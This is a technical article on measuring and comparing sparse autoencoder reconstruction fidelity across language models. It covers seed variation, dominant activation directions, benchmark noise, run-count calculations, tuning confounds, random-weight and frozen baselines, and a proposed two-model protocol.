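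Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. To measure what each group contributed, the researchers set randomly chosen latents to zero and recomputed the reconstruction, removing four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency. Removing unstable latents still changed explained variance only slightly, while removing stable ones reduced it much more. The effects on GPT-2's next-token loss followed the same pattern.

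Comparing four unstable latents with one stable latent favored the unstable ones, because four of them together are active on up to 0.72% of tokens, while one stable latent is active on 0.44%. Low activation frequency therefore can't explain their small effect.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents lie mostly in a subspace that is nearly the same in each run and has fewer dimensions than the one stable latents occupy. The effective rank of the unstable directions was about 59–65% of the activation's dimension, compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. Autoencoders trained on synthetic data with concepts confined to a few dimensions likewise recovered the right subspace but not the individual concepts.

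### Why scores can agree when latents differ

Squared error depends only on the sum of the active latents' contributions, and different sets of latents can have the same sum. Suppose an activation is $a v$, where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $a$ is positive. One latent pointing along $v$ can reconstruct it exactly. So can two latents on either side of $v$:

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_2 = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u,$$

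where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both latents have the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is $a v$.

Another run might use the same angle $\theta$ with a different direction $u'$, perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$. Its latents would have a cosine similarity of $\cos^2\theta$ with those of the first run. At 60 degrees, that is 0.25, well below the threshold for a match. Both runs would still have zero error with two active latents, so their FVU and L0 would be the same.

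Similarly, if a group of related concepts occupies a few dimensions, an autoencoder can cover those dimensions with many sets of latent directions, and several of these sets may give almost the same error. This fits the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

FVU can also come out almost the same across seeds because it averages the error over all tokens. Two runs have the same number of latents, but one may use some of them for rare concepts that the other misses. If each run reconstructs some tokens better than the other does, the differences can nearly cancel in the average.

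An autoencoder can reconstruct well without using unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built new autoencoders from the ones that recurred most often, and trained them briefly. These autoencoders explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. This training also made some of the latents less reproducible, which suggests that some less reproducible directions help reconstruction.

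### Why the most important latents in GPT-2 rarely recur

Despite the weak effect of unstable latents, Delisle and Tan found that the latents most important to GPT-2 were less likely to recur in another run than latents chosen at random. They measured a latent's importance by how much the subject model's cross-entropy rises when the latent is set to zero in the reconstruction. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 chosen at random.

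They trace this to the dominant direction that massive activations create. Each run reconstructs that direction from several partly aligned latents, much like the two in the example above, but the latents' components at right angles to it differ between runs. In the ten models they tested, 38 to 106 latents per autoencoder, or about 1% of the live ones, helped reconstruct the direction, and almost none of them recurred with another seed.

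The example also explains why these latents seem so important. At an angle of 60 degrees, each of the two latents has the value $a$. Removing one produces a squared error of $a^2$, the same as removing both. Three quarters of that error lies along $u$, where the two contributions had canceled and the activation has no component. Removing a single latent can disturb the subject model in a way that has little to do with the concepts on the token. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction, and this produced 97.5% of the total rise in cross-entropy.

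This doesn't contradict the results of Gerasimov and colleagues. Delisle and Tan found that, across all latents, the more important ones were slightly more likely to recur, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. On GPT-2, 60% of the 300 most important latents recurred, compared with 47% of all live ones. Only a few dozen of the most important latents are exceptions to this trend, and a random sample of unstable latents would include few of them.

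### Training without the dominant direction

Removing the dominant direction before training makes these latents unnecessary. The table shows how this changed the sharing rates in six of the models that Delisle and Tan tested. Each rate is an average over comparisons between one run and four others.

| Subject model | Share of variance in the dominant direction | All live latents, ordinary training | Top 50, ordinary training | Top 50, direction removed |
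|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

Under ordinary training, 5.5% of the most important latents in GPT-2 recur when the autoencoder is retrained with another seed, compared with 92% in Gemma-2-9B. With the direction removed, the rates are 73% and 94.5%. Most of the original difference therefore came from how the autoencoders handled that one direction, so it is poor evidence that Gemma has much more definite concepts.

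The top-50 rate depends on more than the strength of the direction. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 have nearly the same share of variance in the direction, but their top-50 rates were 39.5% and 5.5%. In Llama, the massive activations occur mainly at the first position in the text. The latents that rebuild the direction are active almost only there, and they account for a smaller part of the total importance.

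How researchers rank the latents can matter as much as training. In a separate set of ten runs on GPT-2, leaving the first position out of the importance measure raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70% without any retraining.

An L1 penalty also reduces the ambiguity. In the two-latent example, the values add up to $a/\cos\theta$, or $2a$ at 60 degrees, whereas one aligned latent has a value of only $a$, so the penalty favors the aligned latent. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, top-50 sharing rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and fidelity barely changed, with FVU outside the dominant direction going from 0.1394 to 0.1387.

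However, the penalty doesn't reliably fix the problem. In the set of ten runs, which used a penalty with the same nominal weight and also clipped large gradients, a typical autoencoder had only 53 live latents and an FVU of about 1.

Removing the dominant direction does not make the whole set of latents reproducible. The sharing rate for all live latents went from 46.6% to 44.3% in GPT-2 and from 47.8% to 61.4% in Qwen, leaving more than a third unmatched in both models. A study that reports how many latents two subject models have in common therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs on each model. If two autoencoders for the same model share only half their latents, a low overlap between different models is weak evidence that their concepts differ.

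### Repeated evaluation and repeated training in benchmarks

Benchmark scores for latent quality also vary with the seed. Chanin audited the SAEBench suite in two experiments. In one, he ran each evaluation five times on the same trained Gemma Scope autoencoder, which has about 65,000 latents, and changed only the evaluation seed. The spread in scores therefore comes entirely from the benchmark.

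| Benchmark | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

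Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting a few latents impairs recognition of one category but not others. The last column shows how much two single evaluations must differ for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. It is about 3.9 times the standard deviation, partly because five evaluations give only a rough estimate of that deviation. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, the required difference is almost as large as the score.

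These thresholds help someone decide whether two particular autoencoders differ, but not whether the difference would survive retraining. The other experiment tested that, using the four Matryoshka variants and their three training seeds. When Chanin evaluated the fixed autoencoder repeatedly, the score for probing with five latents on the smaller collection of datasets had a standard deviation of only 0.003. Across the retrained autoencoders, however, the training seed accounted for 64% of the variance in that score and the choice of variant for only 9%.

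For nine of the 34 scores in the training experiment, a different variant was best with each of the three seeds. If the best variant were chosen at random for each seed, this would happen 38% of the time, or for about 13 of 34 independent scores. The result is what we would expect if those scores contained little information about such similar variants.

Fidelity was much more consistent across seeds, and the variants ranked in the same order by squared error with every seed. A researcher who can train only one autoencoder per model can therefore compare squared error more reliably than most of these benchmark scores.

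### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the gap relative to the variation between runs. Suppose we train $n$ autoencoders on each of two models, and the scores on both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times this amount. The measured difference will vary around the true gap $\Delta$. To have an 80% chance of exceeding the cutoff, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it:

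$$\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(2.80)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If the standard deviation is 0.001 and we want to detect a gap of 0.002, we need $16 \times 0.25 = 4$ runs per model. Halving the gap to 0.001 raises the number to 16. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when the number is small, because it treats $\sigma$ as known. When we estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs, the cutoff is higher, and the first case needs about five runs instead of four.

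If the two models have different standard deviations, the formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{8\,(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Under ordinary training, the gap between Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B is 0.113, more than 13 times Qwen's spread of 0.0084, so chance is a very unlikely explanation even with few runs. With the dominant direction removed, the gap is only 0.0026. Detecting a gap this small would take about 80 runs per model if Qwen's spread were still 0.0084 and Gemma's were negligible. But Qwen's spread also fell, to 0.00056, and at that level the formula gives less than one run.

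In practice we would still want at least three or so runs, since a single run gives no estimate of the spread. The figures for Qwen are approximate, because Delisle and Tan measured its spread over only three runs and on different text from that used to measure the gap. When one model has a much larger spread than the other, it should get most of the extra runs. At three hours per run, 80 runs on Qwen would take ten days on one GPU, so reducing the variation with a better training recipe may take much less GPU time than averaging over it.

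If a pilot study has five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it could be between about a third and more than eight times the planned number.

### What resampling the evaluation text leaves out

Many papers give a confidence interval for a single trained autoencoder's score by resampling the evaluation text. The usual method is to draw articles at random from the evaluation set, allowing duplicates, recompute the score, and repeat this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

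Every draw uses the same trained weights, so if the run happened to end with a slightly high error, all thousand scores reflect that error and the interval is centered near it. More evaluation text makes the interval narrower but doesn't move its center to the average over seeds. A very narrow interval may therefore mean only that the researchers measured one run precisely.

Delisle and Tan measured top-50 sharing on GPT-2 after removing the dominant direction. Resampling only the articles gave an interval of 69.5% to 78.5%. Resampling seeds and articles together in the separate set of ten runs gave 58.8% to 69.1%, which doesn't overlap with the first interval. The ten runs also clipped gradients and used a fixed batch order, so the seeds may not explain the whole difference. But the first interval doesn't account for variation in training, whether from seeds or from settings.

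If every run is scored on the same small sample of text, an unusual sample could shift all the scores in the same direction, and averaging over more runs wouldn't remove the shift. Using the same articles for both subject models helps if the articles are unusually hard for both, because part of the shift cancels in the difference between their scores. Delisle and Tan used a joint method that accounts for variation from both seeds and articles. For each draw, they selected a new set of seeds and a new set of articles, then used the same articles for every selected seed.

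## Equal settings, separately tuned settings, and published comparisons

When autoencoders for two subject models differ in fidelity, researchers often attribute the gap to the models because both autoencoders had the same training. The argument runs as follows:

1. The experimenter used the same recipe for both models.
2. The same recipe costs both models the same amount of fidelity.
3. So the gap comes from the models.

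The first premise is ambiguous. One experimenter might give every autoencoder 32,768 latents, and another might give every autoencoder eight latents per dimension of the activation. Both could say they used the same recipe for every model, but they would measure different gaps in fidelity whenever the models' dimensions differ.

The second premise is more doubtful. As with token budgets, an unsuitable recipe adds error, and the same recipe may add different amounts for the two models. Delisle and Tan's results for Qwen-2.5-7B showed this for the dominant direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give more extreme examples in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with the same learning rate, number of tokens, L0 and width per dimension. In some versions they froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values drawn to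 match the covariance of the activations. The table gives the average explained variance over three seeds at an L0 of 160.

| Autoencoder | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.805 |
| JumpReLU, frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.000 |
| JumpReLU, frozen encoder | −0.017 | 0.414 |
| BatchTopK, frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.426 |
| BatchTopK, frozen encoder | 0.112 | 0.408 |

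The JumpReLU autoencoder with a frozen decoder worked on Gemma but explained nothing (0.000) on Llama in any of the three runs. The one with a frozen encoder worked on Llama but not on Gemma. BatchTopK autoencoders with frozen decoders worked on both models, so Llama's activations can't be the whole reason for the JumpReLU failure there. Nobody would use these partly frozen autoencoders in practice, and the fully trained ones differ by only 0.047. But the frozen ones show that a training recipe can fail on either of two ordinary language models and succeed on the other.

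The second premise doesn't have to be exactly true, however. The conclusion holds as long as the difference in extra error is much smaller than the gap. Suppose that an unsuitable learning rate adds

$$s = 0.004\,\big(\log_2(\eta/\eta^*)\big)^2$$

to the error, where $\eta^*$ is the best rate for that model. A rate twice the best one costs 0.004, and a rate four times the best one costs 0.016. If the recipe comes from earlier work on model A and model B needs a rate four times lower, B loses 0.016 and A loses nothing. That could explain a gap of 0.01 but not one of 0.10. If the shared rate lies halfway between the two optima on a logarithmic scale, each model loses 0.004 and the losses cancel.

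Equal settings can also support a conclusion when they put the better-scoring model at a disadvantage. If the larger model reconstructs better even though its wider autoencoder was trained on the same number of tokens, longer training would probably widen its lead.

### Tuning each model separately

An alternative to equal settings is to find the best settings for each model and compare the results. This removes the advantage of whichever model the shared settings were designed for, but the comparison then depends on how thoroughly the experimenter tuned each model's settings.

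Suppose that randomly chosen settings give errors spread evenly between the best possible error $E^*$ and $E^* + w$. The lowest error among $N$ trials is on average

$$E^* + \frac{w}{N+1}.$$

With $w = 0.10$, tuning with four trials gives an error that averages 0.020 above the best possible, while 20 trials give an average of 0.005 above it. An experimenter who tries 20 settings on a familiar model and four on a new one would therefore find an average gap of 0.015, even if the two models are equally easy to reconstruct.

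Choosing the best of several runs also selects for lucky seeds. Even if every setting were equally good, the lowest of 20 scores would be about 1.9 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of four about 1.0. Delisle and Tan found little seed variation on most models, so this bias hardly matters there. On Qwen they found a spread of 0.0084, which would make the difference between the best of four trials and the best of 20 about 0.007. Retraining with the chosen settings on new seeds, and reporting only those runs, removes this bias.

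Experimenters can equalize the search by giving both models the same number of trials. Equal GPU time would give a larger model fewer trials, because each run takes longer. The search range should also include both models' best settings. If model A's best learning rate is $3\times10^{-4}$ and model B's is $5\times10^{-5}$, a search between $1\times10^{-4}$ and $1\times10^{-3}$ can find only A's, however many trials B gets. If the best value found is at the edge of the range, the range probably needs extending.

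The search also has to compare settings at the same L0. Otherwise, the setting with the lowest error will often be the one with the most active latents. The trial runs can't be much shorter than the final ones either, or they will tend to favor learning rates that are too high for the final runs.

Reporting a whole frontier avoids choosing a single L0. For each model, the experimenter plots the lowest error found at each L0, with a separate curve for each width. If one model's curve is lower throughout, its advantage doesn't depend on which L0 is reported. If the curves cross, which model has the lower error depends on L0. The lowest error found also depends on how many trials were run, so the number of trials per point should be equal too.

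### Fidelity at a fixed cost and attainable fidelity

Whether undertraining is an error depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher with a week of GPU time may want to know which of two models' autoencoders will have higher reconstruction fidelity with that much compute. If the larger model's autoencoder would still be far from convergence after a week, the comparison should reflect that.

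Another researcher may want to know whether one model's activations are harder to describe with a given number of latents. That depends on attainable fidelity, the level each autoencoder would reach with enough training and suitable settings. An unfinished run doesn't measure that. For example, the ranking of the two Pythia models at 10 million tokens was valid for runs of that length but misleading about longer ones.

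Attainable fidelity needs a fixed width and L0, since a wide enough autoencoder could reconstruct anything. The two questions call for different choices:

| Choice | Fidelity at a fixed cost | Attainable fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | Same tokens if text is scarce, same compute if GPU time is | Until each autoencoder stops improving |
| Learning rate | Best for a run of that length | Best for training to convergence |
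| Width | Same number of latents if people have to store or examine them | Same width, then same width per dimension |
| L0 | Same number of active latents | A curve over several values for each model |
| Dead latents | Part of the result | Prevented or revived on both models |
| Search for settings | Counts toward the cost | Same number of trials, over a wide enough range |

Width is the least settled of these choices. Giving every autoencoder the same width is useful for measuring how well a fixed number of directions can describe each model's activations, while using the same ratio of width to activation dimension is useful for measuring how overcomplete an autoencoder has to be, meaning how many more directions than dimensions it needs. Neither is the natural default, so a comparison of models with different dimensions is more convincing if it includes both.

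When total training time is fixed, the time spent searching for settings can change the result of a comparison between models. If a run takes 12 hours and 120 hours are available, the experimenter has ten runs. If a model works well with default settings, the experimenter could use all ten to train autoencoders for different layers, but if it takes six trials to find a learning rate, only four runs are left.

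### Estimating the limit from several budgets

Training to convergence is often too expensive, but runs of several lengths can give an estimate of where the error would settle. A common assumption is that the error approaches its limit as a power of the number of tokens:

$$E(T) = E_\infty + a\,T^{-b}.$$

Each doubling of the tokens then reduces the error by a constant fraction $r$ of the previous reduction. With errors $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ at three successive doublings,

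$$r = \frac{E_2 - E_3}{E_1 - E_2}, \qquad E_\infty = E_3 - (E_2 - E_3)\,\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The numbers below are invented to show how this can change a comparison.

| Tokens | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.300 | 0.330 |
| 200 million | 0.260 | 0.280 |
| 400 million | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| Estimated limit | 0.220 | 0.205 |

Model B has the higher error at every budget, but its error is falling faster and its estimated limit is lower. That estimate is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If B's last error were 0.253 instead of 0.250, its estimated limit would rise by 0.016 to 0.221, and the models' limits would be tied. It's safer to use four or more budgets, average the error at each over several seeds, and check whether the shorter runs predict the longest one.

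The constant $E_\infty$ belongs in the formula even if the data seem to fit without it. Gao and colleagues studied how error falls with compute and with width. They had not expected a nonzero limit, but including one substantially improved both fits. Without it, the fitted curve must eventually fall to zero, which would exaggerate how much a model could gain from further training.

Explained variance can also rise substantially after an apparent plateau. In one of the JumpReLU runs by Korznikov and colleagues, it was 0.80 after 5% of training, 0.82 after 10% and 0.86 at the end. Most of the gain came early, and they describe this as an early plateau, but unexplained variance still fell by 30% after the first 5% of training, from 0.20 to 0.14. That improvement of 0.06 is larger than the gap of 0.047 between their fully trained autoencoders for Gemma and Llama.

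### What published comparisons matched, tuned and repeated

Published comparisons differ in which of these controls they include. Gao and colleagues compared models of increasing size in the GPT-4 family. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) compared GPT-2 with CRATE, an architecture that replaces the usual MLP with a sparse coding step. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia models with versions with random weights. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

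| Comparison | Held equal | Tuned | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 family, by size | $k=32$, relative depth, length of activations | Learning rate, extrapolated from small runs | None given with the result |
| CRATE and GPT-2 | Depth, dimension and training text of the subject models | Not stated with the scores | Not stated with the scores |
| Trained and random Pythia | Dimension, width of $64d$, $k=32$, 100 million tokens | One main recipe, with other widths and $k$ tested on Pythia-160M | Several seeds for interpretability scores |
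| Diffusion and ordinary models | Dimension, about 16,000 latents, L0, 150 million tokens, text | None described | One autoencoder per layer and L0 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B | Width of $32d$, L0, 500 million tokens, learning rate | None described | Three seeds at an L0 of 160 |

A missing control leaves another explanation open, but the result may still be correct. The other explanation can account for the result only if its effect is large enough and in the right direction.

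Gao and colleagues found that larger subject models need more latents to reach the same error, and that error also falls more slowly with width on those models. Undertraining is an unlikely explanation if these autoencoders, like those in their other width experiments, trained to convergence. Chance is also unlikely if the order is consistent across several sizes. The shared $k$ is a more serious alternative. In their formula for GPT-4, the part of the error that depends on width falls as

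$$n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)}.$$

The exponent is −0.19 for $k=64$, −0.16 for $k=32$ and −0.13 for $k=16$, so error falls more slowly with width when $k$ is smaller. If larger models need more active latents per token, as suggested earlier, using $k=32$ for every model could produce both the higher error and the slower improvement. Repeating the experiment at several values of $k$ would show whether the effect of model size persists when larger models get more active latents. The finding is sound for $k=32$ and useful to anyone planning an autoencoder for a larger model at that $k$.

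Bai and Ma controlled the subject models unusually well. In their one- to three-layer comparisons, CRATE and GPT-2 have the same dimension and depth, nearly the same number of parameters, and the same training text, so a difference between them could reasonably be due to the architecture. But their evidence concerns how well a language model can describe the latents, not how well autoencoders reconstruct the activations. Adding an autoencoder raised one such score by 34.8 points on CRATE and 38.1 on GPT-2. Another score fell by 10.2 points on CRATE and rose by 6.5 on GPT-2. Bai and Ma take the smaller improvement on CRATE as a sign that its representations are already closer to optimal for interpretability.

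A poorly fitted autoencoder on CRATE would also give a smaller improvement. The autoencoders follow an earlier Anthropic recipe with an L1 penalty. If they all used the same L1 coefficient, L0 could differ between the two models. It could also differ between layers, as it does in Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders, and that might explain why the GPT-2 autoencoders' scores in this study fall in later layers. Comparing L0 and squared error across models and layers would help decide between these explanations.

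The autoencoders in *DLM-Scope* are closely matched. Dream-7B has the same activation dimension as Qwen-2.5-7B, and LLaDA-8B the same as Llama-3-8B, so equal width and L0 are also equal relative to dimension. The number of training examples may still differ, because the researchers trained separate autoencoders on masked and unmasked positions of the diffusion models, and on average half the positions are masked. If the 150 million tokens include the positions each autoencoder skipped, these autoencoders had about half as many examples as those for the ordinary models. That is probably still enough to make undertraining a minor concern, since the autoencoders have only about 16,000 latents.

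The scores are harder to compare than the training. *DLM-Scope* calculates explained variance without subtracting the mean, dividing the squared error by $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$. With $\gamma$, the length of the mean relative to the spread around it, the relation to the usual FVU is

$$1 - \text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

An FVU of 0.20 gives a score of 0.90 when $\gamma$ is 1 and 0.98 when $\gamma$ is 3. Two models with the same FVU can therefore appear to differ substantially.

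The effect on the subject model's loss isn't directly comparable either, because diffusion models predict masked tokens and ordinary ones predict the next token. In early layers of both diffusion models, inserting an autoencoder with few active latents lowered the loss, but this effect was absent or much weaker in the ordinary models. A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss doesn't mean higher fidelity. The KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the autoencoder, which Gao and colleagues also measure, would count any change in the predictions as an error.

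*DLM-Scope* also compares two autoencoders trained with equal settings, one on the base version of Dream-7B and the other on the instruction-tuned version, by inserting each into the tuned model. They performed almost identically in five of the six layers tested, but in the deepest layer the base model's autoencoder raised the loss much more. Scoring both autoencoders on the same activations avoids most problems with the metric, but it works only for models whose activations are closely related.

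### Random subject models as a floor

A fidelity score is easier to interpret next to the score for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues made such models from Pythia by replacing each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the original token embeddings, the input vectors that represent each token. They also used Pythia's weights from before training and, as a control, the trained model with a new random vector at each position instead of a token embedding.

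Across sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the random models' reconstruction scores were broadly closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The control often had far lower explained variance, so the scores can reflect a lack of structure, but in this setting they didn't clearly separate learned structure from the structure that text has in a random network. A subset of runs with one billion tokens gave similar results, so undertraining is an unlikely explanation.

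A short calculation shows how random weights can preserve sparse structure. If an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of concept strengths and the columns of $D$ are directions, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions change, but the same few concepts stay active. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks with ReLUs. The outputs seemed almost as sparse for unstructured Gaussian inputs as for inputs built from sparse concepts, so random networks may create some sparse structure as well as preserve it.

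For two subject models A and B, with random versions $A_0$ and $B_0$, an experimenter can calculate

$$\big[E_A - E_B\big] - \big[E_{A_0} - E_{B_0}\big].$$

If the versions with random weights show the same gap as the trained models, the gap probably comes from dimension, architecture or tokenization rather than from what the models learned. If they show no gap, learning is a better explanation. The autoencoder training recipe could still be responsible, though, because training a language model can give it massive activations or a large offset that its random version lacks, and those may interact with the recipe.

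The random models with Pythia's original starting weights were less similar to the trained models than the re-randomized ones were, perhaps because the size of the weights changes greatly during training. Loss recovered isn't useful for any of the random models, because they predict very badly with or without an autoencoder.

These results are better for comparing trained and random models of the same size than for identifying trends across sizes. With a width of $64d$ and 100 million tokens, the average latent activates about 98,000 times on the smallest Pythia model but only about 12,000 times on the largest.

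### Frozen autoencoders as a floor

Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained subject model and restrict the autoencoder instead. Their frozen-decoder version fixes the decoder directions at random values, so the autoencoder learns only when to use each direction and how strongly. Their frozen-encoder version fixes the encoder rows at random values, so training sets only the thresholds and the decoder directions. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

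The table gives explained variance for their BatchTopK autoencoders at an L0 of 160, with the initialization they chose for each version in their main experiments.

| Autoencoder | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.887 | 0.805 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.812 | 0.699 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.555 | 0.426 |
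| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.562 | 0.424 |

An autoencoder whose directions stay close to random values explains 79% of the variance on Gemma's layer 12, only 7 points less than a fully trained one. Explaining 79% of the variance is thus weak evidence that an autoencoder has found directions the model uses. Similarly, in a synthetic test with 3,200 known concepts, BatchTopK autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but learned directions close to only three of the concepts.

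Fidelity still distinguished fully trained autoencoders from those with frozen parts better than other measures did. The fully trained autoencoders had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, but they did significantly better on a probing test in only 21 and on a fact-editing test in only 20.

Fully trained autoencoders explain 0.047 more on Gemma's layer 12 than on Llama's layer 16, each roughly halfway through its model. With decoders frozen at random directions, which set the floors, the difference is 0.144. Learning the directions removes 66% of the error left at the floor on both models, so it seems to help about equally. Most of what makes Llama harder to reconstruct here is already present with random directions.

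The difference in dimension is one likely reason. An L0 of 160 is 6.9% of Gemma's dimension and 3.9% of Llama's, and the same number of random directions captures a smaller share of a larger space. The 0.047 therefore doesn't establish that Llama's concepts are less sparse. The agreement at 66% could also be partly a coincidence, because the figure for Gemma's layer 19 is 75%, which means that two layers of Gemma differ more on this measure than the two models do.

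### A protocol for two models

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether activations from model B, which has a dimension of 4,096, are harder to reconstruct at attainable fidelity than those from model A, which has a dimension of 2,048. Before training, the experimenter decides on the smallest gap that would matter, such as 0.02 in FVU outside the dominant direction. The experimenter uses the same text, relative depth and treatment of first tokens for both models, then centers the activations on the geometric median, scales them by one constant and handles the dominant direction separately.

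The main setting is a TopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents and $k=64$. Each run completes its own learning rate decay.

| Stage | Runs | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| Five learning rates, each twice the last, on both models at 200 million tokens | 10 | 2.0 billion |
| Best rate and half of it, on both models at 800 million tokens | 4 | 3.2 billion |
| Chosen rate with three new seeds, on both models at 200, 400 and 800 million tokens | 18 | 8.4 billion |
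| Model A with 16,384 latents, three seeds at 800 million tokens | 3 | 2.4 billion |
| Model B with $k=128$, three seeds at 800 million tokens | 3 | 2.4 billion |
| Frozen decoders on both models, three seeds at 800 million tokens | 6 | 4.8 billion |
| Random-weight versions of both models, three seeds at 800 million tokens | 6 | 4.8 billion |

The whole protocol takes 50 runs and 28 billion tokens. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100 GPU for 500 million tokens, and at that speed the protocol would take four weeks on one GPU. It should take less time than that, because their autoencoders were at least twice as wide. An experimenter can also stop early if the gap disappears in the first three stages. Three seeds are a starting point, and the spread between their results shows whether measuring a gap of 0.02 requires more seeds.

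The search lets the experimenter choose a rate for each model and see the gap between models at every shared rate, which is the gap an equal-recipe comparison at that rate would have shown. The second stage guards against choosing a rate that suits only short runs. If half the chosen rate works better, the experimenter also tries a quarter.

The fourth stage gives both autoencoders 8 latents per dimension. The fifth, which uses A's narrower autoencoder for the comparison, also gives both models the same $k/d$. According to the formula from Gao and colleagues for GPT-4, halving the width from 32,768 to 16,384 at $k=64$ adds about 0.035 to the error, and doubling $k$ at the larger width removes about 0.039. If similar figures hold here, the choices of width and $k$ could together shift the gap by about 0.07.

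Three invented outcomes show how to read the results. Each number is B's error minus A's.

| Comparison | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same learning rate, 200 million tokens | 0.130 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Separate learning rates, 200 million tokens | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| Separate learning rates, 800 million tokens | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| Equal width per dimension, $k=64$ | 0.075 | −0.023 | 0.015 |
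| Equal width per dimension and equal $k/d$ | 0.036 | −0.062 | −0.024 |

In the first outcome, tuning and longer training barely reduce the gap, and it stays above 0.02 under every way of matching the autoencoders. If the extrapolated limits and the KL divergence also support this result, and the alive fractions are similar, the experimenter can reasonably attribute the gap to the model. The random-weight runs then show how much of the gap exists without any language-model training. If $B_0$ is also 0.110 worse than $A_0$ in the main setting, the likely causes are dimension and architecture.

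In the second outcome, using separate learning rates and more tokens removes four fifths of the original gap, and the rest is below the threshold. Equal settings would have led to the wrong conclusion about attainable fidelity, though the result would still be correct for 200-million-token runs at that learning rate.

The third gap remains after tuning and longer training, but it falls below the threshold at equal width per dimension and reverses at equal $k/d$. B's activations are harder to reconstruct with 32,768 latents and 64 active at a time, but not when these numbers are in proportion to its dimension. A claim about the model is therefore justified only if it states which quantities the experimenter held equal.
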